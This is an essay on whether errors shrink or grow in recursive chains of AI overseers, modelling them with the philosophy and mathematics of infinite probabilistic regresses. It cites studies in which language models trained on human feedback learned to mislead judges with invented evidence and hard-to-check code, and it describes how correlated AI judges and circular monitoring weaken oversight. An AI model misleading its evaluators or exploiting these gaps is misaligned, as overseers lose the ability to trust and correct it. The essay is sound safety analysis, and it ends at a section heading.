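# Convergence and error compounding in recursive chains of AI oversight

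## Why supervising stronger AI leads to chains of overseers

Scalable oversight is the field of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they lack the time or skill to check. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making limited human oversight sufficient for training. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues were using it for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts. In several proposals, people oversee one AI system, which helps them oversee a stronger one, which in turn helps with the next.

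An *overseer* here is any person, AI system or team that judges another system's work or supplies the signal that system learns from. A *chain of oversight* is a sequence in which each overseer trains, assists or checks the next. Each step is a *link*, and the starting point, usually unaided human judgment, is the *ground*. Nobody yet knows in general whether mistakes shrink or grow as a chain gets longer.

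### Training from human feedback

Many goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down. No one has a formula for a good backflip, but most people know one when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this fact. An AI agent controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari game. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a score. If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

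e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

The agent meanwhile trains to maximize its score. Because the reward model stands in for the person, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way of training chatbots. It already contains a short chain, in which a person trains the reward model and the reward model trains the agent.

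All of this assumes that the person can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far that holds. People can do some tasks themselves, and an AI system can learn these by imitating them. People cannot do other tasks but can judge the results, as with the backflip. In a third group of tasks, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) gives the example of managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. Jan Leike, one of the inventors of the 2017 method, argued in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks AI systems can do, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same, so at some point the systems will be able to do tasks that people cannot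 reliably evaluate.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with human-style feedback on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. In programming, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training while correctness barely changed, and the judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In one version of the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had picked up habits such as citing invented evidence and writing code that passed simple tests but was harder to read. Much of the judges' error was due to the time limits, but a time limit is a fair stand-in for work that people couldn't check with any amount of time.

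According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, existing oversight techniques still largely work on today's systems. The report's concern is that these techniques depend on properties of current AI, such as reasoning in readable text, that may not last.

### Building a stronger overseer from a weaker one

If a person cannot judge an AI system's work well enough alone, an obvious remedy is to give them help from AI systems they can still oversee. Three proposals from 2018 do this in different ways.

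*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed *recursive reward modeling*. People first train an assistant on a narrow task with ordinary human feedback. That assistant helps them judge a more capable agent, which then helps them judge the next. To rate a novel, for example, a person might rely on one assistant's plot summary and another's notes on the characters.

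*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced *iterated amplification*. In this method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, so its copies can take on harder subquestions in the next round.

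Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for competing answers before a human judge and point out flaws in each other's arguments. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) group the first two of these with several later methods meant to let weaker systems oversee stronger ones, and use debate as one of the games for testing the idea. So far these methods appear mostly in research papers. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

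### Why trust the last overseer?

The overseer at the end of a long chain judges work that nobody at the start could have judged. We presumably trust it because the previous overseer found it trustworthy, but then we need a reason to trust that overseer too. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, raises this problem for language models that grade other language models: "who or what monitors the judges?" Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches the same problem from a theory of what a judge can perceive. A judge can certify only the distinctions it can draw itself, so certifying the judge would take another judge that can draw finer distinctions, and that judge has the same limitation.

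Philosophers have known of a similar problem for about two thousand years. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) illustrates it with a man who believes there is a poisonous snake under his bed because a neighbour told him of an escape from the zoo. The neighbour heard it from the police, who heard it from the zoo's director, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Each reason is good only if there is another good reason behind it. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus reported that such a series can go on forever, stop somewhere, or turn back on itself. This is called *Agrippa's trilemma*, after an earlier figure to whom scholars trace it and about whom little is known. The sceptics thought all three options were hopeless.

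In oversight, an infinite regress means that every judge has its own judge. Corrada-Emmanuel considers such infinite monitoring chains inevitable whenever nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the experts on trust. Sextus objected that an endless series has no starting point for establishing anything. But the chain's length may be the smaller problem. In Mahran's theory, if there are only finitely many things to tell apart, a series of ever sharper judges must end with one that can tell them all apart. However, nobody is in a position to certify that a real judge has reached that point.

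Most actual proposals end the chain of overseers somewhere. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes recursive reward modeling as a hierarchy of learned evaluators that rests on human judgment. Philosophers call the corresponding view foundationalism, and the standard objection is that the stopping point looks arbitrary, since it is unclear why one reason should need no support when others do. Human judgment is a natural place to stop, but its reliability still has to be shown. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on experts who rated AI responses about mental health. On one criterion, how well the response kept to proper boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, on a scale where 1 means that the raters agree completely and values near 0 mean that a rating mostly reflects who gave it. Disagreement was greatest on suicide and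 self-harm, where one would most want reliable ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn the raters' quirks along with the quality of the responses.

The circle appears in an outside review of a safety case by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, and this one relied on ordinary human oversight of AI systems inside the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that if those systems help to write the code, monitors and logging tools that later watch over AI, the result is a "circular dependence", and oversight is no longer an independent safeguard. Coherentist philosophers, who defend something like the circle, reply that justification belongs to a whole system of beliefs that support one another. Bertrand Russell objected that such a system can be perfectly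 consistent and still false, like a realistic novel. Similarly, agreement between AI judges doesn't show whether they are right. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that if two judges disagree about which answers are correct, at least one of them has made a mistake, and we can know this without knowing the answers.

Philosophers have defended the endless series of reasons only in the last few decades. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find that when each reason makes the next one merely probable, the starting point matters less and less as the chain gets longer. This goes against C. I. Lewis's argument that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Their mathematics, which the sceptics did not have, can be applied to chains of oversight.

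### Kinds of error

Knowing what sort of errors occur helps in judging whether they grow. *Random* errors fall on either side with no pattern. With enough comparisons they largely cancel, because the reward model fits the general tendency of the answers. In their 2017 work with clips, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and their agents still learned.

*Systematic* errors all go in the same direction, so training on more data reinforces them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) tested an AI judge on pairs of research-paper sections, one written by a human expert and one by a language model. The judge preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the set-up. Training on these verdicts would have pushed writing further in the wrong direction. Tuning the grading criteria on a set of good human-written sections reversed the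 preference, but this method requires examples known to be good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that research on AI safety is full of tasks for which human judgment is itself systematically flawed. For those tasks, the trusted examples would contain the same flaw.

*Correlated* errors are mistakes that several overseers tend to make on the same cases. They matter because the usual defence against an unreliable judge is to ask more judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this helps. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much evidence as

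n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges, made by prompting each of five open-weight models in two different ways, had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5. Stronger judges turned out to share more of their mistakes. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

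*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) concludes that AI overseers are becoming more alike in what they miss as people rely on them more. Mixing strong and weak judges helps somewhat. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but on the same questions a majority vote of three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

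An overseer is *sound* if its judgments are good enough for the task at its level, and *faulty* otherwise, so a sound overseer can still make mistakes. A judge that errs at random in one case out of ten may be sound, because training with it can still produce a good successor. A judge that is right 99% of the time may be faulty if its job is to catch sabotage and it never notices a certain kind. An overseer that was sound for one system can also be faulty for the next, more capable one, even if the overseer hasn't changed.

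### Multiplying the links

The simplest reason to worry about long chains is that small chances of failure add up. Suppose that each link has a 99% chance of producing a sound overseer, and that the chain works only if every link does. A chain of ten links then has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of working, and a chain of a hundred has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance. To get back to 90% with a hundred links, each would have to succeed 99.9% of the time. Engels and colleagues multiply probabilities in the same way when they model oversight in steps, because every step must succeed. The plan for automated safety research that Bowkis and colleagues examine looks at first like the same kind of chain, in which Agent 0 supplies the evidence that Agent 1 can be trusted, Agent 1 does so for Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability.

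The multiplication assumes that one faulty overseer spoils everything after it. If later overseers can notice and repair an earlier mistake, the product gives the chance that nothing ever went wrong, which is lower than the chance that the last overseer is sound. The multiplication also assumes that each link has a 99% chance of succeeding once all the earlier ones have, although judging may well get harder as the systems get stronger. Shared causes of failure can make the chain safer than the product implies. If a single hidden flaw in the method would ruin either every link or none, a hundred links are exactly as safe as one. In 2018, Leike and colleagues asked whether the mistakes of one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training can dampen them, for instance by using several agents or by having agents look for one another's errors. They left the question open, but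 suggested that if the errors stay within bounds, one could argue for the whole hierarchy by induction, from a first case and a step that always holds.

An induction depends entirely on its first case. Yet Leike and colleagues also expected the person's share of the work to shrink with every step, and in Atkinson and Peijnenburg's chains of reasons the starting point matters less as the chain gets longer. This raises two questions about any chain of oversight. The first is whether the last overseer's reliability settles towards a definite value as the chain gets longer, and whether that value is a good one. The second is how much the soundness of the initial human judgment still matters in a long chain.

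## The dispute over endless chains of probable reasons

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume described how doubt might wear away any belief. Suppose someone judges a claim to be probable. People make mistakes, so the person should ask how reliable that judgment was and become a little less confident. But this assessment of reliability is also fallible and needs its own correction, and so on without end. Hume argued that the corrections would continue "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

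The American philosopher C. I. Lewis had a similar worry but concluded that the series must stop somewhere. In *Mind and the World Order* (1929), he held that all our knowledge of nature is only probable, and that a judgment of probability is valid only if its premises eventually lead back to something certain. In a 1946 book, he put it more bluntly: "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain."

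The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach disagreed with Lewis. Their dispute, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg have reconstructed, began with a letter in 1930 and lasted until 1952. Reichenbach compared knowledge to "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". Lewis did not believe that probabilities could support one another in this way: "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat."

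### Lewis's argument and the missing term

Suppose that a claim q rests on a reason A₁, which is itself only probable. Lewis calculated the probability of q as

P(q) = P(q|A₁) × P(A₁),

where P(q|A₁) is the probability of q given that A₁ is true. If A₁ rests on a further reason A₂, then P(A₁) is also a product of two numbers, and so on. An endless chain therefore gives an endless product of numbers smaller than 1. If each of them is 0.9, the product is about 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. Lewis concluded that without a certainty at the end, every claim would have a probability of zero, which is absurd.

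Bertrand Russell made the same calculation in *Human Knowledge* (1948), apparently without knowing of Lewis's. Russell wrote only that the product "may be expected to be zero", probably because an infinite product of numbers below 1 can be positive if the numbers approach 1 quickly enough. W. V. Quine had used this fact against Hume in lectures in 1946. Quine's objection is correct, but it doesn't address the argument's main mistake.

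Lewis's product is the probability that A₁ and q are both true. However, q may also be true when A₁ is false. If a friend tells me that my train is late, the train may well be late even if the friend made it up. The *rule of total probability* takes both cases into account:

P(q) = P(q|A₁) × P(A₁) + P(q|¬A₁) × P(¬A₁),

where ¬A₁ means that A₁ is false. Lewis and Russell left out the second term.

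Reichenbach pointed this out to Russell in a letter of March 1949, and Russell admitted the error within a month. Lewis and Reichenbach met at a symposium at Bryn Mawr in December 1951. In the published version, Lewis answered that even with the correction, he did not believe that an endless chain would settle at anything but zero, and he challenged Reichenbach to prove otherwise. Reichenbach died in 1953 without having done so.

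Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008), in *Probabilistic Justification and the Regress Problem*, were among those who later took up Lewis's side of the question and rejected it. The proof in their book takes only a few lines. Let α be the probability of q if A₁ is true, and β its probability if A₁ is false. Since P(¬A₁) = 1 − P(A₁), the rule becomes

P(q) = αP(A₁) + β(1 − P(A₁)) = β + (α − β)P(A₁).

With γ = α − β, this is simply P(q) = β + γP(A₁). Suppose for now that α and β are the same at every link. Then P(A₁) = β + γP(A₂), and putting this into the first equation gives

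P(q) = β + βγ + γ²P(A₂).

We can do the same with A₂, A₃ and so on. If the chain ends with the ground Aₘ₊₁, the result is

P(q) = β + βγ + βγ² + … + βγᵐ + γᵐ⁺¹P(Aₘ₊₁).

The ground appears only in the last term. If γ is less than 1, its powers shrink to zero, and the last term disappears as the chain gets longer. The other terms form a geometric series, whose sum is

P(q) = β / (1 − γ) = β / (1 − α + β).

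In Atkinson and Peijnenburg's first example, α = 3/4 and β = 3/8, which gives 3/5. The table compares Lewis's product with the full rule for these values.

| Links | Lewis's product, ground certainly true | Full rule, ground certainly true | Full rule, ground certainly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.656 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.621 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.603 | 0.596 |
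| 10 | 0.056 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Another of their examples helps explain why the probability settles where it does. A bacterium has a 99% chance of carrying a certain trait if its mother carries it, and a 4% chance if its mother does not. The formula gives 0.04/0.05, or 80%. At that level, losses and gains are equal. 1% of carriers' daughters lose the trait and 4% of non-carriers' daughters gain it, and each group makes up 0.8% of the population. If more than 80% carried the trait, losses would exceed gains and the share would fall, and if fewer did, it would rise. The share therefore approaches 80% however common the trait was in the distant past.

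Lewis's answer is correct if β = 0. Then no bacterium can regain the trait once its mother has lost it, and the trait dies out if α is fixed below 1. Even a small β prevents this, but the trait may still become rare. With α = 0.99 and β = 0.001, the probability that a bacterium has the trait approaches only about 9%. Lewis was wrong that the probability must be zero, but the conclusion of an endless chain can still be very improbable.

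### When the starting point stops mattering

In real chains of reasons, some links are stronger than others. If αₙ, βₙ and γₙ are the values for the link between Aₙ and Aₙ₊₁, with q as A₀, the same substitutions give

P(q) = β₀ + γ₀β₁ + γ₀γ₁β₂ + … + γ₀γ₁…γₘP(Aₘ₊₁).

Atkinson and Peijnenburg assume *probabilistic support*, which means that every reason makes the next claim more probable than it would otherwise be, so each αₙ is greater than βₙ. They prove that, under this condition, the sum of all the terms before the last always converges. This matters because, as *The Solvability of Probabilistic Regresses* (2010) reports, the logician Frederik Herzberg had objected that their earlier examples were of a special kind.

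Whether the ground matters depends on the product γ₀γ₁…γₘ in the last term. If the product shrinks to zero, the ground has no effect on the probability of q, and the chain belongs to what they call the *usual class*. Otherwise, the chain belongs to the *exceptional class*, and the probability of q depends on the ground however far away it is.

The difference can be surprisingly subtle. Suppose first that γₙ = 1 − 1/(n+2). The product is

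1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (m+1)/(m+2) = 1/(m+2),

which goes to zero. With βₙ = 1/(n+3), the probability of q tends to 3/4 for any ground. Now suppose that γₙ = 1 − 1/(n+2)². The product begins 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, and after m + 1 factors it equals

½ × (m+3)/(m+2),

which tends to 1/2. With βₙ = 1/((n+2)(n+3)), the probability of q approaches 3/8 plus half the probability of the ground. It could be anything from 3/8 to 7/8, and no amount of information about the links will settle it.

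In both examples, the links get closer to passing on everything they receive. The product goes to zero exactly when the shortfalls 1 − γₙ add up to infinity. In the first example the shortfalls are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have an infinite total. In the second they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 0.64. Atkinson and Peijnenburg put the boundary at shortfalls that shrink like 1/n. This is a good rule of thumb but slightly too strict, since shortfalls of 1/(n ln n) shrink a little faster and still have an infinite total.

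In the most extreme case, α = 1 and β = 0, and each claim is true exactly when the next one is. We can learn nothing about q from such a chain unless we know something about the ground. The traditional complaint about endless chains is therefore right in this case and for chains that approach it quickly enough, but it is wrong for chains whose links stay uncertain.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call the ground's loss of influence in the usual class *fading foundations*. William Roche (2019), reviewing *Fading Foundations*, illustrates it with the bacterial values of 0.99 and 0.04. In a chain of three propositions, raising the probability of the last from 0.1 to 0.9 raises that of the first from 0.168 to 0.890. In a chain of a hundred, the same change raises the first proposition's probability only from 0.796 to 0.801. The ground need not become less probable for this to happen, since even a certain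 ground has almost no effect on the first proposition if the chain is long enough.

This resembles Bayesian reasoning, in which a person's initial opinion of a hypothesis matters less and less as evidence about it comes in. The cause is different, because here nobody learns anything new about the ground, and only the number of uncertain links between it and the conclusion grows.

### Where the justification comes from

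Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that if the ground contributes nothing to the probability of q, all of the support comes from the conditional probabilities, the αs and βs of the links. They discuss an endless line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. Abby gets her water from Boris, who gets it from Chris, and so on. If each person can get water only from the next, and nobody stands at a lake, Abby's bucket stays empty. But if it sometimes rains into the buckets along the way, she may well have water.

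On this view, justification builds up along the chain instead of simply passing from the ground through the links. Peter Klein, the best-known defender of endless chains of reasons, had said that a belief becomes better justified as one gives more reasons for it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree only if "better justified" means that the belief's probability is closer to its final value. In the bacterial example, a longer chain gives a more accurate but lower probability for q. If the ground has a probability of 0.95, the probability of q falls from 0.935 with one intermediate reason to 0.8 in the limit.

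The conditional probabilities need a source too. For the bacteria, researchers can count how many daughters of each kind carry the trait. This separates the example from a fairy tale in which a family inherits the power to turn princes into frogs. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher objected that a conditional probability is by definition a ratio of unconditional ones, so one must know the unconditional ones first. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that this definition is optional. Rudolf Carnap and Karl Popper, among others, treated conditional probabilities as basic. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also never said that an endless chain was the only way to find an unconditional probability.

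A foundationalist can accept all of this. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* points out that the conditional probabilities might themselves rest on a person's basic beliefs. Roche's review makes the related point that the book explains how to get more justification from justification one already has, but not how to get any in the first place. Roche has also argued, in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, that a suitably general foundationalism is compatible with the mathematics. Atkinson and Peijnenburg largely accept this. They do not mind being called foundationalists if it only means that knowledge must make contact with the world somewhere, but they deny that the contact has to be at the end of the chain.

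I think this concession takes away some of the result's philosophical drama.

Trustworthy information is now needed about the links instead of the ground, and a longer chain does not correct mistakes about the links. If the true value of β for the bacteria were 0.01 rather than 0.04, the limit would be 50%, not 80%.

### Doubts about doubts

In Hume's chain, unlike the ones so far, each new judgment concerns the reliability of the previous one. Rescher discussed a modern version in which all we know is that there is a 0.9 probability that there is a 0.9 probability that q has a probability of 0.9, and so on forever. He thought this would tell us effectively nothing about q.

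Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that such a chain obeys the same equations as a chain of reasons. It needs one more number, which Rescher did not give: the probability of q if the statement about its probability is wrong. They choose 0.3. One round of doubt then lowers the probability of q from 0.9 to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84.

The next rounds lower it to 0.804 and 0.782, and it tends to 0.75. Hume was right that every new doubt lowers it, but each reduction is 60% as large as the one before, so all the reductions add up to only 0.15.

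Some philosophers and statisticians have doubted that probabilities of probabilities make sense, especially with infinitely many levels. In reply, Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe a procedure that can be carried out to any number of levels. An assistant tosses a coin from a pile. Some coins in the pile come from a machine that makes coins with probability α₀ of landing heads, and the rest come from a machine that makes coins with probability β₀. The proportions in the pile depend on the bias of coins from a second pair of machines, the proportions of those depend on a third pair, and so on. With each added pair, the probability of heads gets closer to the value given by the series.

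An infinite list of probabilities might contain a hidden contradiction. In *The Consistency of Probabilistic Regresses*, Herzberg (2010) noted that nobody had given a criterion for ruling this out, and proved a theorem that provides one. A follow-up with the same main title, *The Consistency of Probabilistic Regresses* (2013), proved the theorem again with more standard mathematics.

### Loops and networks

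The same method works when the reasons run in a circle. If the last reason in the chain is q itself, P(q) appears on both sides of the equation, so one can solve for it. When all links are alike, the answer is again β/(1 − α + β), for a loop of any length. Loops can also settle cases in the exceptional class. In the second example above, the probability of q could be anything from 3/8 to 7/8, but it has a definite limit of 3/4 if the reasons form a loop. Russell's objection to coherentism still applies, since the probabilities can be consistent with one another without being true.

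Networks, in which a claim has several reasons, behave differently. Suppose that every claim rests on two reasons, which are independent and equally probable. Let α be the probability of the claim if both reasons are true, β if neither is, and ε the average for the cases in which only one is. If each reason has probability p, the claim has probability

αp² + 2εp(1 − p) + β(1 − p)².

After a change of variables, repeating this step is the same as repeatedly squaring a number and adding a constant, the procedure that generates the Mandelbrot set. These probabilities do not fall on the set's complicated edge. If α is greater than β, and neither is 0 or 1, the probabilities converge to a single value, and the ground's influence fades as before.

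The second reason can greatly change that value. As β goes to zero, the limit for a single chain with α fixed below 1 also goes to zero. In the network, if ε is greater than 1/2, the limit stays above zero and tends to (2ε − 1)/(2ε − α), which is about 98% when α = 0.99 and ε = 0.75. The claim is often true even when only one of its reasons is, so a single failure rarely spreads. But this depends on the reasons failing separately. If they are always true or false together, there is never just one true reason, and the network behaves like a single chain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg expect convergence in many networks without full independence, though not necessarily to the same value.

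Networks also help with a problem that the foundationalist Richard Fumerton raised in 1995. Fumerton argued that to believe q because of A₁, one needs a reason to believe A₁ and a reason to believe that A₁ makes q probable. The second reason needs its own support, as does the connection between it and its support, so there are infinitely many endless chains. Atkinson and Peijnenburg apply the rule of total probability to the conditional probabilities as well. If B₁ is a reason for thinking that A₁ supports q, the resulting equation for q has the same form as one with two reasons, A₁ and B₁. The extra chains make the calculation longer but do not by themselves prevent an answer.

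### Objections and replies

Sextus's complaint about the missing starting point goes back to Aristotle. One commentator compares an endless chain to an infinitely long train. Each carriage moves because the one in front pulls it, but without a locomotive, nothing explains why the train moves at all. The comparison works for reasons that entail one another but not for merely probable ones, because each probable link adds something of its own, as if each carriage had a small motor.

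John Post and others argued that if an endless chain could justify a claim, another could justify its opposite. To build such a chain for any claim q, one picks an unrelated statement r and gives "r is true, and if r is true then so is q" as the reason for q. This reason entails q, and it can be supported in the same way with another unrelated statement, and so on without end. The same method works for "not q". Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept the argument for chains of entailments. In a probabilistic chain, however, observation determines the conditional probabilities, and if these give q a probability of 0.8, they give "not q" 0.2. One could invent other numbers that favour "not q", but they would not be evidence for it.

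The most familiar objection is that human minds are finite and cannot go through infinitely many reasons. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that one can stop after a few reasons and calculate the probability of q twice, first as if the next reason were certainly true and then as if it were certainly false. The real value lies between the two results, and adding more reasons can only narrow the range. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.45, three intermediate reasons already place q between 0.844 and 0.906. With α = 0.99 and β = 0.04, even fifty intermediate reasons leave a range from 0.742 to 0.815. How far to go depends on how much accuracy one needs and how many reasons one can handle.

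Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, object that calculating a probability is not the same as having a reason. They imagine Carl, who calculates conditional probabilities brilliantly but cannot understand some of the statements involved. Carl can work out how probable a statement q is without being justified in believing q. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl. They hold that justification has to respect the probability calculus, but not that calculation is enough. The exchange on finite minds continued in a 2019 volume on Klein's work, which includes an essay by Michael Huemer and another by Atkinson and Peijnenburg.

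Dennis Dieks reads Lewis more charitably. He suggests that Lewis may have had in mind only chains in which the second term is negligible, because a claim has hardly any chance of being true if the reason for it is false. For such chains, Lewis's product is approximately right over a limited number of links. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that Lewis had plenty of opportunities to say so, and that a claim can have support apart from the reason someone gives for it. Lewis's 1952 reply also counts against Dieks's reading, because Lewis was willing there to include the missing term for the sake of argument and still expected the result to be zero. Even so, Dieks is right that the dispute depends on β, and we cannot work out from the mathematics how large β is in any particular case.

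Atkinson and Peijnenburg treat probabilistic support as necessary for justification but not sufficient, for two reasons. First, support in their sense is symmetric, so if A₁ raises the probability of q, then q also raises the probability of A₁. Second, q can have a probability well below a half even when every reason in the chain supports the next claim. They do not claim to know what else justification requires.

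An obvious addition is a threshold, so that a claim counts as justified only if its probability is, say, at least 0.9. But then two independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each are justified, while the claim that both are true, at 0.81, is not. Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that avoids this:

J = 1 − log P(q|A₁) / log P(q).

J is 0 if A₁ makes no difference to q, and 1 if A₁ makes q certain. Suppose someone rolls a red die and a blue die, and we learn only that both show more than 4. The probability that the red die shows 5 rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and so does the probability that the blue die shows 6. The probability that both claims are true rises from 1/36 to 1/4. The two claims and their conjunction all have a J of about 0.61. Atkinson and Peijnenburg regard this as a possible step towards a sufficient condition.

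In a later paper, *The dialectics of infinitism and coherentism*, Herzberg (2014) concludes that philosophers should abandon the strong versions of both foundationalism and infinitism (the view that justification requires an endless chain of reasons). In their place, Herzberg sketches a measure of how coherent a set of beliefs is, on which endless chains often score above the minimum.

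## A chain of overseers as a probabilistic regress

Atkinson and Peijnenburg applied their equations to reasons and to bacteria, but the same equations can also describe overseers that inherit soundness from the overseers before them. No published paper appears to have applied the equations to AI oversight, so what follows is a simple model and not an established result. Nobody has measured the model's parameters for a real chain, and it is mainly useful for working out which parameters would matter.

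We count the overseers upwards from the ground, so overseer 0 is the unaided human, overseer 1 is the first AI system that the human trains or checks, and so on. (Atkinson and Peijnenburg count in the other direction, from the conclusion back to the ground.) Let Aₙ be the statement that overseer n is sound. Then α = P(Aₙ₊₁|Aₙ) is the probability that a sound overseer has a sound successor, and β = P(Aₙ₊₁|¬Aₙ) is the probability that a faulty one does. Even if nobody notices the fault, a faulty overseer can have a sound successor if the successor also learns from other sources, such as trusted test data, or if the fault is irrelevant to what the successor needs to learn.

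If rₙ is the probability that overseer n is sound, the rule of total probability gives

rₙ₊₁ = αrₙ + β(1 − rₙ) = β + γrₙ,

with γ = α − β as before. After n links,

rₙ = r* + γⁿ(r₀ − r*), where r* = β/(1 − α + β)

is the limit from the previous section. The influence of the human is γⁿ. In other words, replacing a human who is certainly faulty with one who is certainly sound raises the probability that overseer n is sound by exactly γⁿ.

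### Three chains with the same success rate

In all three chains below, a sound overseer has a 99% chance of producing a sound successor. They differ only in β.

| β | 10 links, human sound | 100 links, human sound | 10 links, human faulty | 100 links, human faulty | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

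When β = 0, we get Lewis's product again, and no later success can make up for an earlier failure. Engels and colleagues use a formula of this kind for repeated risks. If each period of length τ brings a probability p of losing control, the chance of still being in control at time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ).

With β = 0.01, the chain converges to 50%. Lewis and Reichenbach disagreed about whether an endless chain has a definite limit, but having one is little comfort to anyone who has to rely on the last overseer if the limit is only 50%. With β = 0.5, the limit is about 98%, and the chain gets close to it within a few links from either starting point.

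The limit is easier to understand in terms of odds. Rearranging the formula gives

r*/(1 − r*) = β/(1 − α),

so the long-run odds that an overseer is sound equal the rate at which soundness returns divided by the rate at which it disappears. If 1% of sound overseers have faulty successors, a β of 1% gives even odds, and 9% gives odds of nine to one. Making losses ten times rarer improves the odds exactly as much as making recoveries ten times more common. But to reach 99%, β would also have to be 99%, which means that having a faulty predecessor would do no harm at all.

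Recovery matters much less in a short chain. After ten links, the chains with β = 0 and β = 0.01 differ by less than one percentage point, and their reliability depends almost entirely on α. The chance that each link fails is therefore the first concern when planning a chain of five or ten overseers, unless the recovery rate is already large.

### Checks that repair and checks that spoil

The published model closest to this one is in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which considers an AI agent working through a long task. The paper divides the task into units, such as one round of editing and testing code, and assumes that each unit has at least a 95% chance of being correct if all the earlier ones were. The guaranteed chance that everything is correct falls to 51% after 13 units and would drop below half after one more, so the paper places a check after every 13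 units. Each check repairs faulty work with a probability of at least 99% and leaves correct work alone. A task of 100 units needs eight checks, and the chance that at least one of them leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%.

This figure still grows with the length of the task, because Li and colleagues count one failed check as a failure. Suppose instead that a later check can repair what an earlier one missed. Each stretch of 13 units, together with its check, then works like a single link with α = 0.995 and β = 0.99. The probability that the work is correct after the latest check stays near 99.5% however long the task is, even though the probability that every check succeeded goes to zero as the task gets longer. Which probability matters depends on whether mistakes can be undone. A later check cannot restore a database after an agent has deleted the only copy, or undo the release of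 a dangerous system that a faulty overseer approved.

Checks can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues note that language models asked to reconsider their answers sometimes replace right ones with wrong ones, and that people checking AI output do this too. They recommend recording both the errors that a check repairs and the correct answers that it spoils. For example, suppose a reviewer examines every new overseer in the chain with β = 0.01, repairing half of the faulty ones and spoiling 5% of the sound ones. After 100 links, the reviewer raises the chance that the overseer is sound from 57% to 90%, but after ten links the reviewer lowers it from 91% to 90%.

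### Losing human mistakes and human guidance

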